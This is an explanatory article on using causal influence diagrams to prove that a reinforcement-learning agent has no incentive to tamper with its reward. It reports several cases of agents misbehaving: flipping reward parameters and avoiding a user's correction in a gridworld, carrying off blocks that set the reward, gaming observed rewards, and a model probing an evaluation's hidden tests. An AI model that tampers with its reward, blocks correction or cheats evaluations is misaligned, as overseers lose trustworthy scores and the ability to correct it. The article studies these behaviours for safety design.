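# Causal influence diagrams as proof that an AI agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward

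## Reward tampering and the idea of removing the motive

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings in more of it. Reward tampering occurs when the program raises that number by interfering with whatever produces it. Researchers at DeepMind and the Australian National University have proposed a way to rule out this failure in theory, before anyone runs the program. They draw a graph called a causal influence diagram, which shows what the program decides, what its decisions affect and what it receives reward for. They then look for a path in the graph through which the program could gain by tampering. If there is none, a program that is optimal for the objective in the graph has nothing to gain by tampering, however capable it is.

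### Agents, rewards and the reward process

The program that acts is the agent, and the condition of its surroundings at a given moment is the state. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ in the state $S_t$. The next state, $S_{t+1}$, follows with a probability that depends only on $S_t$ and $A_t$, and each state brings a reward $R_t$. A policy is a rule that fixes how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Over an episode of $m$ steps, the agent's objective is the highest expected sum of rewards,

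$$\mathbb{E}[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m],$$

and a policy that reaches the highest possible value is optimal. A chess program might receive 1 for a won game and 0 otherwise, in which case the optimal policy is the one that wins most often.

Textbook treatments take the reward as given. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes is the true one whatever the agent does. The assumption is safe for a chess program inside a simulator, since no move on the board can rewrite the code that counts wins. It looks much less safe in their running example, an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings, because the assistant's actions can change the user. Steering the user towards addictive games may make the user's preferences easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, which raises the ratings,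 although the user might never have endorsed the change at the outset.

The intended reward can differ from the observed reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which applies causal influence diagrams to this problem, defines the intended reward as the one that encourages the task the designer has in mind, and the observed reward as the one that reaches the agent. Both use the same reward function $R$ with different parameters. In state $S_t$, the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ are the parameters the designer would want, and the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ are the parameters installed in the machine at step $t$. Either the user or the agent may change the installed parameters during the episode.

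The reward process produces the reward the agent observes. It consists of the implemented reward function (typically a program on a nearby computer), its input data, and the way people update the function. Reward tampering occurs when the agent inappropriately influences this process. The agent can do so by changing the function or by falsifying the data the function reads.

### Changing the function, falsifying the inputs, and gaming

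Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score, which would be reward function tampering. Everitt and colleagues pair this example with experiments from the 1950s in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update with a reward function that always gives the maximum reward.

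People who install a reward function assume, often without saying so, that certain conditions will hold, and that under those conditions the installed function will match the intended one, at least eventually. Under the paper's definition, an agent's influence on the function is "inappropriate", and so counts as tampering, if it makes one of those conditions fail. Blocking a correction is therefore tampering, just as rewriting the code is. Nobody can detect tampering from a model of states, actions and rewards alone, because one also has to know which part of the world serves as the reward function and what its users assumed.

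In input tampering, the agent corrupts the readings that the reward function receives but leaves the function itself unchanged. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at the destination, and it stops driving. The relationship between the world and the readings normally varies somewhat, as when a camera turns and the picture changes. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that tampering begins when the agent pushes this relationship outside its intended range of variation, for instance by taping a picture over part of the lens.

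In reward gaming, unlike reward tampering, the reward process stays intact, but the designers chose a bad reward and the agent collects it as specified. Kumar and colleagues describe gamed feedback as inaccurate and tampered feedback as insecure. They imagine an AI that manages an economy and is rewarded according to a list of indicators. The AI is gaming if it sacrifices everything the list leaves out, and tampering if it influences survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not.

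The line between gaming and tampering is less clear for inputs than for functions, and Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which a false reading makes the function give the wrong reward. Experiments show how hard it can be to tell the cases apart from scores alone. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in gridworlds, the small chessboard-like environments introduced in DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*. Each has an observed reward and a separate hidden score for what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the designers want laps round a circuit, but GPT-5-mini settled into stepping on and off a single rewarded tile. Çağatan and Zhao count this as reward hacking, and by the definitions above it is gaming, although it earned less observed reward than running the laps: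 GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43, against 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which ran them. In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao call that gap consistent with exploiting the observation channel, which would bring it close to input tampering.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues study the problem in a gridworld of their own that is small enough to reason through completely. An agent moves around and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. In the simplest version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there, and the agent has nothing to tamper with.

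The version that matters here puts the reward function on the floor. Two tiles hold two parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and the observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either $-1$ or $+1$, and it flips when the agent stands on its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the user sets the diamond parameter to $+1$ and the rock parameter to $-1$, the intended values. The episode starts with these values reversed, so rocks earn a point and diamonds lose a point. The designers rely on the agent not walking around the user and not stepping on the parameter tiles, but nothing in the grid prevents it from doing either.

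| Parameter setting | Each diamond in the goal area | Each rock in the goal area | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (wrong) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| After a visit to the user (intended) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| After tampering | +1 | +1 | 2 |

An optimal standard agent, which maximises the expected sum of observed rewards, sets both parameters to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds. It needs to step on only one tile to do this. From the starting position, it can step on the diamond tile and then avoid the user, whose correction would turn the rock parameter back to $-1$. If it has already passed the user, it can step on the rock tile instead. A diamond and a rock in the goal area then bring 2 points per step, while the intended reward is still 0.

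The agent's objective is to maximize the expected sum of observed rewards, and it has found the policy that does so. Tampering is a step in that policy, not the result of a bug in the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues call such a step an instrumental goal, meaning something the agent can bring about that in turn increases its observed reward. They formally claim that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The word "may" is needed because tampering sometimes can't increase the reward, for example when the function already gives the maximum in every state.

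The starting value is deliberately wrong because good reward functions are hard to write from scratch. People often train them from human feedback and correct them along the way, and an agent can benefit from escaping the correction. An agent that never touched the parameter tiles but took a route around the user would also be tampering by the definition above, since it would spend the episode pushing rocks under a reward function that the user would have fixed at the first opportunity.

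An optimal agent's behavior in a gridworld can be calculated, but Kumar and colleagues describe what a trained neural network did in a three-dimensional counterpart. The reward in their environment is the distance, along one axis, between two blocks that the agent can move. The intended task was to gather apples. The standard agent ignored the apples, moved straight to the blocks and carried them off, because shifting a block changed the observed reward far more than any apple could. This result depended on the layout. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to learn that tampering was possible, and the experimenters had to tune the distance. An agent that does not tamper with its reward process may therefore not have discovered yet that it can.

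### Isolation, or an objective that tampering does not serve

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that whether a system tampers depends on its capability to tamper and on its incentives. In this sense, an agent has an incentive to tamper if tampering would increase the quantity it is optimising, regardless of its internal processes. A designer can work on either the capability or the incentives.

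Isolation limits the agent's ability to tamper with its reward. Designers lock or encrypt the reward process, or put it where the agent's actions cannot reach it. Much current practice relies on this, with some success. Simulators keep the reward outside the simulated world, and robotics laboratories often keep the robot away from the machines that calculate its reward. Kumar and colleagues accept that careful design may make the feedback secure in some cases, but they point out that the personal assistant cannot do its job without talking to the person who rates it, so that person cannot be isolated from it. Designers can add tripwires or a penalty for tampering, but a penalty works only if someone detects every form of tampering.

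Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to scale indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They do not prove this, but others share the expectation. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, cites a limiting-case analysis by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne in which an advanced agent intervenes in the provision of its own reward.

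Current models already get past barriers that evaluators set up. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) describes a time horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that a model solves with 50 per cent probability. The model's cheating included packing exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when it excluded them. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

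This is cheating on tasks, and it does not prove reward tampering, because a model that peeks at the tests has not changed how anyone scores them. METR was mainly measuring capability, and it adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect cheating rates. The finding is still relevant to isolation, as are the 2026 security incidents mentioned in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, in which agents cheated or hacked to achieve their evaluation objectives.

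The other defence leaves the reward process within the agent's reach but changes the objective so that the agent cannot score higher on it by influencing that process. In the gridworld, the parameter tiles would stay unguarded, and the agent would gain nothing by stepping on them. This approach is attractive because a lock has to withstand every new skill the agent acquires, whereas better planning does not help an agent exploit something that has no effect on its objective. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe their design principles as robust to arbitrary increases in capability with respect to reward tampering.

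The claim that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward is a strong one to make about systems nobody has built, and it rests on a proof. The designer draws the causal influence diagram of the agent and its reward process and traces the arrows forward from the agent's decision. If no chain of arrows runs from the decision through the reward process to the objective, tampering cannot be a means to reward, provided the diagram includes every influence that exists in the real system. Finding such a chain shows only that tampering might increase reward, because an arrow marks a possible influence, which may have no effect in the actual system.

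## How a causal influence diagram represents an agent and its reward

To certify that an agent cannot gain by tampering with its reward, a designer points to arrows that are missing from a graph, so the argument depends on what the arrows mean. The arrows show which things can influence which others. A numerical model added to the graph specifies how strong each influence is, and lets the designer calculate what the reward would have been if the agent's choice had changed one thing and left the rest alone.

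### Three kinds of node, two kinds of arrow

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. A machine-learning system recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its objective is the person's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the person is, but the system cannot measure activity and has only the step count from a fitness tracker.

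The diagram of this system has four nodes. Calorie intake is a decision node, which represents a choice the agent makes. Fitness is a utility node, which represents a quantity the agent tries to maximise. Physical activity and step count are chance nodes, which represent all the other variables. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum. By convention, decision nodes are squares, utility nodes are diamonds and chance nodes are circles.

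Solid arrows run from physical activity to step count, from physical activity to fitness, and from calorie intake to fitness. Each stands for a causal influence, meaning that an outside change to the variable at the tail might change the variable at the head, but not the reverse. A dotted arrow, called an information link, runs from step count to calorie intake and means that the agent knows the step count when it decides. No dotted arrow runs from physical activity to calorie intake, so the recommendation can depend on activity only through the step count.

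A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. The graph must contain no cycles, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which gives the formal definitions that the tampering proofs rely on, also requires that utility nodes have no children. The 2019 paper omits this requirement because it makes some situations awkward to draw, including the Markov decision process.

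Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams to help people make decisions. Their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) dates the invention to the mid-1970s and describes how a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of an earlier account, starts from the observation that most people have no training in mathematical descriptions and find them hard to follow. The arrows in these diagrams did not have to be causal. Judea Pearl's work on causal models supplied the reading in which an arrow represents the effect of an outside intervention. The DeepMind researchers require that reading of every arrow, whereas earlier writers often required it only downstream of the decision. The DeepMind researchers also use the diagram to predict what a system will do once somebody has trained it to maximise an objective, rather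 than to advise a decision-maker.

### The diagram of a Markov decision process

For an episode of three steps, the diagram has eight nodes: the states $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, the rewards $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, and the actions $A_1$ and $A_2$. There is no third action because the episode ends at the third state. Each state has solid arrows to the next state and to its own reward, and each action has a solid arrow to the next state. Dotted arrows from $S_1$ to $A_1$ and from $S_2$ to $A_2$ show that the agent sees the current state before it acts.

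A causal influence diagram has a state node for each time step, and the node's value is the state at that step. Textbook drawings of the same process usually have a node for every possible state instead, with arrows for the moves between them. Using a node for each time step keeps the graph free of cycles even if the agent walks in circles. If the agent is back on its starting square at the third step, $S_3$ has the same value as $S_1$.

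This version assumes that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and what the rewards are. If it does not, the designer adds a chance node for the unknown quantities, with arrows to the states or rewards that depend on them and no information link to any action. The agent must then infer these quantities from experience, so $A_2$ needs dotted arrows from earlier states, actions and rewards as well as from $S_2$. The arrow from $R_1$ to $A_2$ gives a utility node a child, which is why the 2019 paper dropped the rule that utility nodes cannot have children.

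The arrows leading forward from $A_1$ show how the first action can affect the agent's rewards. They lead to $S_2$ and on to $R_2$, and from $S_2$ to $S_3$ and on to $R_3$. They never lead to $R_1$, since the first reward depends only on the first state. Every route passes through the state of the world, because the diagram contains no reward function for the agent to interfere with.

### Adding a reward function that the agent can change

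Everitt and colleagues in the reward tampering paper put the reward function into the graph as nodes of its own. The node $\Theta_t$ holds the parameters installed at step $t$, and $\Theta_*$ holds the intended ones. Each reward now has two parents, $S_t$ and $\Theta_t$. The installed parameters change from step to step according to a probability

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t),$$

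so $\Theta_{t+1}$ has four parents: the parameters installed before, the intended parameters, the state, and the agent's action. The fourth of these is the one that makes tampering possible. From $A_1$ there is now a chain of arrows to $\Theta_2$ and from there to $R_2$. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the paths from the first action to the rewards include these:

| Path | What it can stand for in the gridworld |
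|---|---|
| $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ | The agent pushes a diamond into the goal area, and the diamond counts at step 2 |
| $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ | The diamond is still there at step 3 |
| $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ | The agent flips a parameter, and the flipped parameter sets the reward at step 2 |
| $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$ | The flipped parameter stays in place until step 3 |
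| $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$ | The agent moves to a position from which the parameters change at the next step |

Users care about the states and rarely about the parameters themselves, so the designers want the agent to earn its reward only along the first two paths. The $\Theta$ paths may give a standard agent an instrumental goal to tamper.

Deleting the arrow from each action to the next $\Theta$ still leaves the last path in the table, through which the agent can influence the reward function by way of the state. For example, locking the reward code so that the agent can't write to it directly would correspond to deleting the arrows from actions to $\Theta$. If the agent could still persuade an engineer to change the code, the path through the state would remain, because the engineer's beliefs are part of the state.

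The graph does not distinguish tampering from legitimate correction. When the agent visits the user and the user corrects the parameters, the influence runs along the same arrows as when the agent steps on a parameter tile. The difference lies in the users' assumptions, which the paper records separately from the arrows as a set of permitted combinations of state and action.

### What a missing arrow claims

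Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram requires the designer to assume more than drawing one does. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for health researchers on common mistakes in such graphs, recommends drawing an arrow when one suspects a direct effect on at least one individual, or is unwilling to assume that there is none. It interprets the absence of any path from one variable to another as a claim that changing the first would not change the second for anyone in the population.

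Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* uses a contest to show that an arrow between two variables does not guarantee a statistical association between them. Two coins are spun, and the prize depends on whether they match, so both coins have an arrow to the prize. If each coin lands heads half the time, the chance of a match is one half whether the first coin shows heads or tails, so seeing that coin doesn't help the player predict the prize. Turning it over would still change the result every time.

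Shachter also describes a case in which a missing arrow did damage. For years the accepted model of bidding for contracts assumed that, once a company knew its own bid, its competitors' bids gave no further information about the contract's value. This was false, because a company that wins an auction learns that everyone else valued the prize less, and so it probably paid too much. The assumption remained in the mathematics until 1971, when three analysts worked backwards from bidding patterns that had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on leases in the Gulf of Mexico. A diagram would at least have shown the omission as a missing arrow between two nodes.

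Because of this asymmetry, Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams only to rule out an instrumental goal, never to show that one is present. To rule one out, the designer must make a strong assumption for each arrow left out, and the diagram cannot show whether those assumptions hold for the real machine.

### From the graph to a numerical model

To calculate anything, the designer needs to know how each variable depends on its parents. *Agent Incentives* provides this with a structural causal influence model, which has four parts:

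$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the causal influence diagram. $\mathcal{E}$ contains one outside random factor for every node, standing for whatever the model leaves unexplained about it. $F$ contains a function for every node except the decision, and $P$ is a probability distribution over the outside factors. Each function gives the value of its node from the node's parents and its own outside factor:

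$$V = f^V(\mathrm{Pa}^V, \mathcal{E}^V).$$

All the randomness in the model comes from the outside factors, and the functions are deterministic. The outside factors must also be independent of one another. If a power cut could both stop the agent's work and reset its reward function, the designer therefore has to draw it as a node with arrows to the two nodes it affects, rather than include it in the outside factors of each.

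The model leaves the decision's function unspecified because the agent supplies it. This function is the policy $\pi$, which determines the decision from what the agent observes and one outside factor that allows it to randomise, so that $D = \pi(\mathrm{Pa}^D, \mathcal{E}^D)$. Adding a policy gives every variable a function, so the whole episode can be computed from the top of the graph to the bottom for any setting $\varepsilon$ of the outside factors. The definitions cover a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of an entire policy for a Markov decision process.

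A toy model with one decision is enough to show how tampering pays. The agent chooses $D$, which is either gather or edit. $S$ is the number of diamonds delivered, and it is 1 if the agent gathers and 0 if it edits. $\Theta$ is the reward function, which stays intact if the agent gathers and becomes edited if the agent edits. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } \Theta = \text{intact},\\ 10 & \text{if } \Theta = \text{edited}.\end{cases}$$

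The diagram's four arrows are $D \to S$, $D \to \Theta$, $S \to R$ and $\Theta \to R$. The only outside factor that has any effect is the one that lets the agent randomise.

| Decision $D$ | Diamonds $S$ | Reward function $\Theta$ | Reward $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| gather | 1 | intact | 1 |
| edit | 0 | edited | 10 |

Gathering earns 1 and editing earns 10, so an agent that edits with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $(1-p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot 10 = 1 + 9p$. This is largest at $p = 1$, so the only optimal policy is to edit every time and deliver no diamonds. The arrow from $S$ to $R$ allows an influence that particular reward values may cancel. An intact reward function gives one point per diamond, but an edited one gives 10 however many diamonds arrive.

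The reward tampering paper uses only a probability for each value of a node given its parents, which is enough for many purposes, but functions carry more information. In Shachter's contest, the chance of a prize is one half whatever the first coin shows. The same would be true of a contest in which the second coin alone decided the prize, with heads winning, so the probability tables for the prize given the first coin would be identical. Yet turning over the first coin always changes the outcome in Shachter's contest and never does in the other. Only the functions distinguish the two contests, and the arrow from the first coin can be left out only in the contest that the second coin decides.

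*Agent Incentives* cites the statistician Philip Dawid's "functional influence diagram" of 2002 as an informal forerunner of its model. But Dawid (2014) favours an approach to causation without deterministic functions, which he finds more straightforward philosophically and mathematically. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) extend the formalism for the economics of computing systems, adding inputs that have no probability distribution and explicit limits on what an agent may choose.

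### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$, sets the variable $X$ to the value $x$ from outside. It replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function and all the outside factors unchanged. The arrows into $X$ no longer have any effect, but the arrows out of it still do. For another variable $W$, $W_x$ denotes its value after the intervention, which *Agent Incentives* calls its potential response. In the toy model, for example, $R_{\text{gather}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{edit}} = 10$.

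An intervention can also set variables that the agent does not choose. Suppose the agent's policy is to gather, and the designer applies $\mathrm{do}(\Theta = \text{edited})$. The agent still gathers and the diamond still arrives, so $S = 1$, but the reward is now 10. The reward function has changed although nobody in the model changed it. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) reports that critics object to such "small miracles" because overriding a function amounts to breaking a law of nature. The backtracking alternative keeps all the functions and imagines different outside factors instead. In the toy model, $\Theta$ would then be edited only if the agent edited it, in which case no diamond would arrive. The intervention is useful here because it separates two consequences of the agent's editing that otherwise always occur together, the changed reward function and the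 missing diamond.

The tampering analysis needs one further step, which is to set a variable to the value it would have had under different circumstances. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains this with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. A patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, because the drug causes headaches. If he gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken without it, he takes none, and the drug does nothing. If his aspirin is instead fixed at an ordinary dose, the drug works. Holding a variable at a chosen value can therefore give the opposite result from holding it at the value it would have had. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) writes the outcome in the first case as $Y(1, M_0)$, where 1 means that treatment is given and $M_0$ is the value the intermediate variable would naturally take without treatment.

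For an agent the corresponding quantity is the utility $U$ with $X$ set as if the decision had been $d$. The symbol is $U_{X_d}$, and the definition is

$$U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) := U_x(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } x = X_d(\varepsilon).$$

Computing $U_{X_d}$ takes two runs with the same outside factors $\varepsilon$. The first run sets the decision to $d$ and records the value of $X$. The second lets the agent follow its own policy but forces $X$ to the value from the first run. Any effect of $d$ on the result must travel through $X$, because nothing else in the second run depends on $d$. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts. In their example, $U_{O_d}$ is the chance that a user clicks on the post the system actually shows, given the opinions $O$ the user would have formed after seeing a different post $d$.

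In the toy model, if the policy is to gather, $R_{\Theta_{\text{edit}}}$ is computed in two runs. The first run sets the decision to edit, which leaves $\Theta$ edited. In the second run, the agent gathers and delivers its diamond, and the reward under the edited function is 10. For $R_{S_{\text{edit}}}$, the first run delivers no diamonds, and the second run scores that result with the intact function, so the reward is 0. The agent cannot bring about either combination, because it must either deliver a diamond or edit the function, and cannot do both.

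| With a policy of gathering | $S$ | $\Theta$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, nothing altered | 1 | intact | 1 |
| $R_{\Theta_{\text{edit}}}$, only $\Theta$ as if the agent had edited | 1 | edited | 10 |
| $R_{S_{\text{edit}}}$, only $S$ as if the agent had edited | 0 | intact | 0 |

Switching from gathering to editing therefore raises the reward by 9 through the reward function and lowers it by 1 through the diamonds. These effects sum to 8, but the actual difference between the two actions is 9, because losing the diamond lowers the reward only while the function is intact. Effects along separate paths need not add up when the variables interact, so a claim about what an agent gains through a variable has to specify the policy that governs everything else. The test for an instrumental control incentive does this by comparing $U_{X_d}$ with the ordinary utility under optimal policies.

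## The test for an instrumental control incentive

In the toy model, the agent can get more reward by editing the reward function because its decision can change the function and the function can change the reward. An instrumental control incentive formalizes this. Checking the definition directly requires a full numerical model, because it compares two expected rewards, but a theorem lets a designer rule out the incentive from the graph alone.

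### The definition

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define the incentive for models with a single decision $D$. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the sum of the utility nodes, and let $\mathbf{pa}^D$ be the values the agent has observed when it decides, which they call the decision context. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ in that context if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

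$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \;\big|\; \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0.$$

The difference in the brackets is how much the agent's utility would change if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under the decision $d$. If the expected difference is not zero, part of the agent's utility depends on how its decision affects $X$.

The formula doesn't specify how many decisions $d$ must produce a difference. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version of the definition, called a control incentive. Under that version, one alternative decision is enough, provided that the context in which it makes a difference has a positive probability.

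The agent in the toy model observes nothing, so it has only one context, and its only optimal policy is to edit, for a reward of 10. The alternative decision, gathering, would leave $\Theta$ intact. If the agent follows its policy and edits while $\Theta$ is held at intact, the intact function gives a reward of 0 because the agent delivers no diamonds. Since 0 differs from 10, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on its reward function.

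The definition requires what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through $X$. In his example of the drug and the aspirin, the decision corresponds to the drug, $X$ to the aspirin and utility to the patient's recovery. The toy model's natural indirect effect is $0 - 10 = -10$. Its magnitude is larger than the difference of 9 between the two actions, because if the agent chose to edit the function but the function stayed intact, the agent would get neither the inflated score nor the diamond.

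Changing the reward for editing, and nothing else, shows how the words "every optimal policy" and the sign $\neq$ affect the result.

| Reward after editing | Optimal policy | Its reward | Reward with $\Theta$ as under the other action | Incentive on $\Theta$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | edit | 10 | 0 | yes |
| 1.01 | edit | 1.01 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | either action | 1 | 0 for an agent that edits, 1 for one that gathers | no |
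| 0.5 | gather | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

In the last row, the agent does its job and leaves the function alone, but it still has the incentive because it would lose half its reward if the function were different. An instrumental control incentive can therefore be an incentive to keep a variable as it is, as well as to change it. This is useful for studying tampering, which includes blocking a correction as well as rewriting the code. In the third row, gathering is an optimal policy whose reward does not depend on $\Theta$, and one such policy is enough to remove the incentive. An agent that is indifferent between the two actions might still edit, but its objective gives it no reason to.

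### Why a missing path rules the incentive out

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if at least one numerical model with that graph contains the incentive. Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* states when this happens: a single-decision diagram admits the incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$,

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U,$$

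where a dashed arrow stands for a chain of any number of arrows.

To apply the theorem, the designer marks every node they can reach from the decision by following arrows forward, then marks every node from which a chain of arrows leads to a utility node. The agent may have an instrumental control incentive only on nodes with both marks. A computer can do this quickly even for a large graph. Everitt and colleagues point to PyCID, an open-source Python library that implements causal influence diagrams.

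In the three-step diagram with a reward function that the agent can change, chains of arrows lead from the first action, $A_1$, to $\Theta_2$ and $\Theta_3$, and both have arrows to rewards. The diagram therefore leaves open an instrumental control incentive on them. The parameters installed at the start, $\Theta_1$, and the intended parameters, $\Theta_*$, also influence rewards, but no chain of arrows leads to them from $A_1$, so the diagram rules out an incentive on either.

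The proof that a missing path rules out the incentive starts by fixing a policy and a setting $\varepsilon$ of the outside factors, which gives every variable a definite value. If no path runs from the decision to utility through $X$, then either the decision cannot reach $X$ or $X$ cannot reach utility.

Suppose no directed path leads from the decision to $X$. Then replacing the decision with $d$ does not change $X$, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. This follows by working down the graph, because a node keeps its value if its parents and its outside factor keep theirs, and no ancestor of $X$ changes. Forcing $X$ to take the value $X_d(\varepsilon)$ therefore leaves it at the value it already had, so utility does not change.

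Suppose instead that the diagram has no directed path from $X$ to utility. Then $\mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every value $x$, including $X_d(\varepsilon)$, so $X$ does not affect utility, whether or not the decision can change $X$.

In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every setting $\varepsilon$, so the expected values are equal and there is no incentive. In the toy model, deleting the arrow $D \to \Theta$ gives the first case, because $\Theta$ stays intact whatever the agent does. Deleting $\Theta \to R$ gives the second, because editing the reward function no longer changes the score. Designs that pass the test remove one of these arrows.

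The argument holds for every policy, optimal or not, for every choice of functions and probabilities that fits the graph, and for every single run as well as on average. Greater capability therefore cannot undermine the conclusion, because the proof already covers any policy a better planner would find.

The theorem depends on the arrows being causal, and data on how the system behaves may not reveal an error in them. Suppose $X$ always copies the decision, and utility equals $X$. A diagram of this situation could have an arrow from the decision to utility and none from $X$, and it would still predict the right frequencies under every policy. But the test applied to that diagram would find no instrumental control incentive on $X$, even though the agent has one. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show that the looser causal conditions in earlier work on influence diagrams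 are not enough for their test.

A reward process consists of several variables, and an agent may have an incentive on all of them together without having one on any of them alone. For example, suppose the machine keeps two copies of the reward function, editing changes both, and the agent gets 10 if at least one copy is changed. Restoring one copy makes no difference to the reward because the other is still changed, so the agent has no incentive on either copy alone. Restoring both reduces the reward to 0, so the agent does have an incentive on the pair. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), extends the definition and the theorem to sets of variables. A diagram admits an incentive on a set if and only if a directed path from the decision to utility passes through at least one member. A designer who finds no such path through any part of the reward process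 has therefore ruled out an incentive on the whole.

### What a path does and does not prove

The other half of the theorem states that, whenever the path exists, some model with that graph contains the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by building one. In their model, the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Both $X$ and the utility therefore equal the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, for a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under the decision 0, the variables after it would copy that 0 and utility would be 0. The two utilities differ, so the agent has the incentive.

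No test that uses only the graph can do better, because any test that excluded the incentive for more variables would be wrong about at least one of these constructed models. A missing path excludes the incentive in every model with that graph, but a path guarantees only that at least one such model has it, and that model may be very different from the system the designer is building.

In the toy model, the path $D \to S \to R$ runs through the diamonds, so the graph allows an incentive on them. But the optimal agent edits, and its reward would still be 10 if $S$ had the value it would take under gathering. The agent therefore has no incentive on the diamonds, which are the only thing its designers care about.

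Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. He suggests that a proof might resemble an existing result for statistical dependence, which shows that two variables are almost always dependent when the graph allows them to be. "Almost always" would mean that exceptions require exact coincidences among the numbers. A reward function edited to give the same maximum in every state contains such a coincidence, so we might learn little about tampering agents from a result of this kind.

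The test also cannot measure how strong an incentive is. Rewards of 10 and 1.01 for editing produce the same graph and the same result, although at 1.01 the agent gains only 0.01 more than it would by gathering, and a small penalty for editing would make gathering the better choice. Everitt and colleagues count this as a weakness, since it prevents comparisons between incentives, and as a strength, since a designer can reach a firm conclusion without knowing any of the quantities.

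### Useful to control but out of reach

In the first version of this theory, published in 2019, Everitt and colleagues used a broader test. They looked for variables that an agent would benefit from controlling if it could, a property decision theorists call a positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected that this overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. For example, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it.

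Value of control has its own definition. Let $V$ be the most that the agent can expect to earn by choosing its policy. Let $V_X$ be the most it can expect to earn if it also chooses how $X$ behaves, by giving $X$ any new function of the same parents. The variable has positive value of control if

$$V_X > V.$$

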